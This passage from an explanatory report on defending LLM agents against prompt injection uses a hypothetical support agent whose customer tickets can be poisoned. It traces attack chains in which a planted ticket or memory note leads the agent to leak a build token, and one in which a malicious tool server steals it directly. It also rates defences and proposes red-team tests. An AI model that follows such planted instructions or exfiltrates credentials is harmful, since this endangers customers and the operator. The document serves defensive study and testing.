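Larkfield's agent has all three. It can't give up A, because customers write the tickets. Without B, it would answer from public manuals and have no access to other customers' tickets or the build server. Without C, it would draft replies for Dana to check and send. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any private data.

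Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious harm such as a misleading answer, and that users may accept warnings without reading them. It also says that some useful agents, such as those that run in the background with no user to consult, won't fit the rule well.

The rule also counts properties per session, so it can miss an attack that spans two sessions. Suppose the agent reads a planted ticket in one session and saves a note. In a later session, it reads only Larkfield's own notes but can use the build server and send email. The later session seems to have only B and C, although a stranger influenced the note. Larkfield would need to keep the note's source label to see that the session has all three properties.

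### Defences rated by stage

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, wrote the survey that divides attacks into seven stages. They also rated 21 classes of defence, most of which act on only one or two stages. The table gives eight of the classes, with the ratings from their text:

| Class of defence | Stages | Loss of usability | Effort to install | Effort to maintain |
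|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection filters | Initial access, persistence, command and control | Low | Low | High |
| Planning before reading | Initial access | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separating instructions from data | Initial access | High | High | Medium |
| Safety training | Privilege escalation | Low | High | Varies |
| User confirmation | Persistence, final action | Medium | Medium | Low |
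| Least-privilege tool access | Lateral movement | Medium | High | Medium |
| Sandboxing | Final action | High | High | Low |
| Canary tokens (decoy secrets that raise an alarm) | Final action | Low | Low | Low |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that strong prevention reduces usability. Sandboxing and separating instructions from data can prevent an attack outright, but both score badly on usability and ease of installation. Filters and canary tokens are easy to add, but filters only make an attack less likely, and canary tokens raise an alarm after someone has taken the data. They found no defence against reconnaissance, the stage in which a hijacked model explores what it can access.

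These ratings are the researchers' judgements and depend on how the survey groups defences into classes, so the table understates the coverage of designs that combine several mechanisms. The survey cites CaMeL as an example of separating instructions from data, a class it rates as stopping only initial access. But CaMeL's policies also check an email's recipient and contents before it is sent, which protects the final stage.

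### Compromised tools and stolen secrets

Labels protect only the data that passes through the agent's software. FIDES assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it cannot defend against a server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, which changed its description after installation. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tests a defence against poisoned descriptions that uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

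However, a malicious tool server on the build server can take the token without fooling the planner or needing the agent to make a tool call, so no rule applies. The defence fails in a different way if an attacker takes over an engineer's account, because the ticket database will label whatever the attacker writes as trusted.

Once the token has left Larkfield, the agent can't limit the damage, whatever planner it uses. Larkfield would need short-lived tokens, narrow scopes and a stricter update service to do that.

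### Better odds or enforced limits

Some engineers would combine several imperfect defences, such as a hardened model, a classifier and an approval step for risky actions. These are fairly easy to add, and the models are improving. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. CaMeL made a large difference only for two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which 36.1% and 24.6% of attacks had succeeded without it. A company with a current model might reasonably prefer a small risk to an agent that fails many more of its ordinary tasks.

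The argument for enforced limits is that a model that resists known attacks may not resist new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues themselves warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which attack success against defences inside the model rose from near zero to over 90% once attackers adapted. It also tested a defence that checks tool calls outside the model, where attack success was 4.2% before the attack adapted and 2.6% afterwards. The test was very small and didn't include CaMeL, so it supports the argument only weakly.

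Enforced limits are also not absolute. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that several such systems ask a person what to do when an action breaks a rule, and people often approve dangerous requests. The alternatives have drawbacks too. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of the 41 defences it reviewed need extra computing and 18 rely heavily on another language model.

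Whether Larkfield can accept a defence that sometimes fails depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Larkfield has to rely on the model for the wording of replies, where a failure usually harms one customer. But a defence that fails once in a thousand attempts isn't good enough for the build token, especially when Larkfield can keep the token away from the agent.

### Testing from the planted ticket to the stolen token

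*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing agents with poisoned pages, malicious tool outputs, compromised plug-ins, attacks through memory and attacks that spread between agents. Many failures appear only after several tool calls, so short tests underestimate the risk. AgentDojo covers only the middle of the attack chain, because it puts the attacker's text directly into a tool's output and scores what the agent does. It doesn't measure retrieval or what an attacker could do with a stolen token.

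Larkfield could test the whole chain on a copy of its system, with a dummy update service and a canary token in place of the build token:

1. A tester submits a planted ticket from a trial account, and staff answer and close it as usual.
2. After the ticket has entered the index, another tester opens a new session and asks questions that real customers have asked.
3. The software records whether the search returned the ticket, whether the agent's plan changed, which tools ran and whether the canary token left the server.
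4. If it did, the tester tries to publish a release with it from an outside computer.
5. Larkfield revokes the token, and the tester tries again.

The tester should rewrite the ticket after each failure, as a real attacker would. Larkfield should also run its ordinary support cases through the same system, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every security test.

Full runs are a slow way to find rare failures. At the illustrative success rate of 0.72% used earlier, testers would have a 49% chance of missing the failure in 100 independent runs, and would need about 415 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can learn about the later links much faster by starting where the agent has already adopted the ticket's advice. The last two links then succeed together 72% of the time, so testers would have about a 98% chance of seeing the failure at least once in three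 runs. These starting points should come from full runs where possible, since Chang and colleagues found that agents can react differently to text placed directly in the context.

### The first link to cut

Larkfield should start with the build token. In the earlier illustration, attacks through the token harmed an average of 14.4 customers per attempt. If a better model followed instructions in planted tickets a tenth as often, the average would fall to 1.44. If the agent couldn't reach the token, the attack would end at the third link, with a success rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.8%. Assuming, as before, that a successful attack of this kind harms one customer, the average would be 0.008.

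The change is also comparatively easy. Larkfield can give the sub-agent a narrower token, run the diagnostic scripts on a machine that doesn't hold the build token, and accept releases only from the approved workflow. These measures let the agent keep all its tasks and also protect the token from a malicious tool server.

Next, Larkfield should restrict the script names and email addresses that a document can influence. It should then add the list of permitted readers, to keep other customers' invoices out of a reply to the attacker's own ticket. Larkfield can leave securing retrieval until last, because the agent needs strangers' tickets to do its job and the planted ones look much like the rest.
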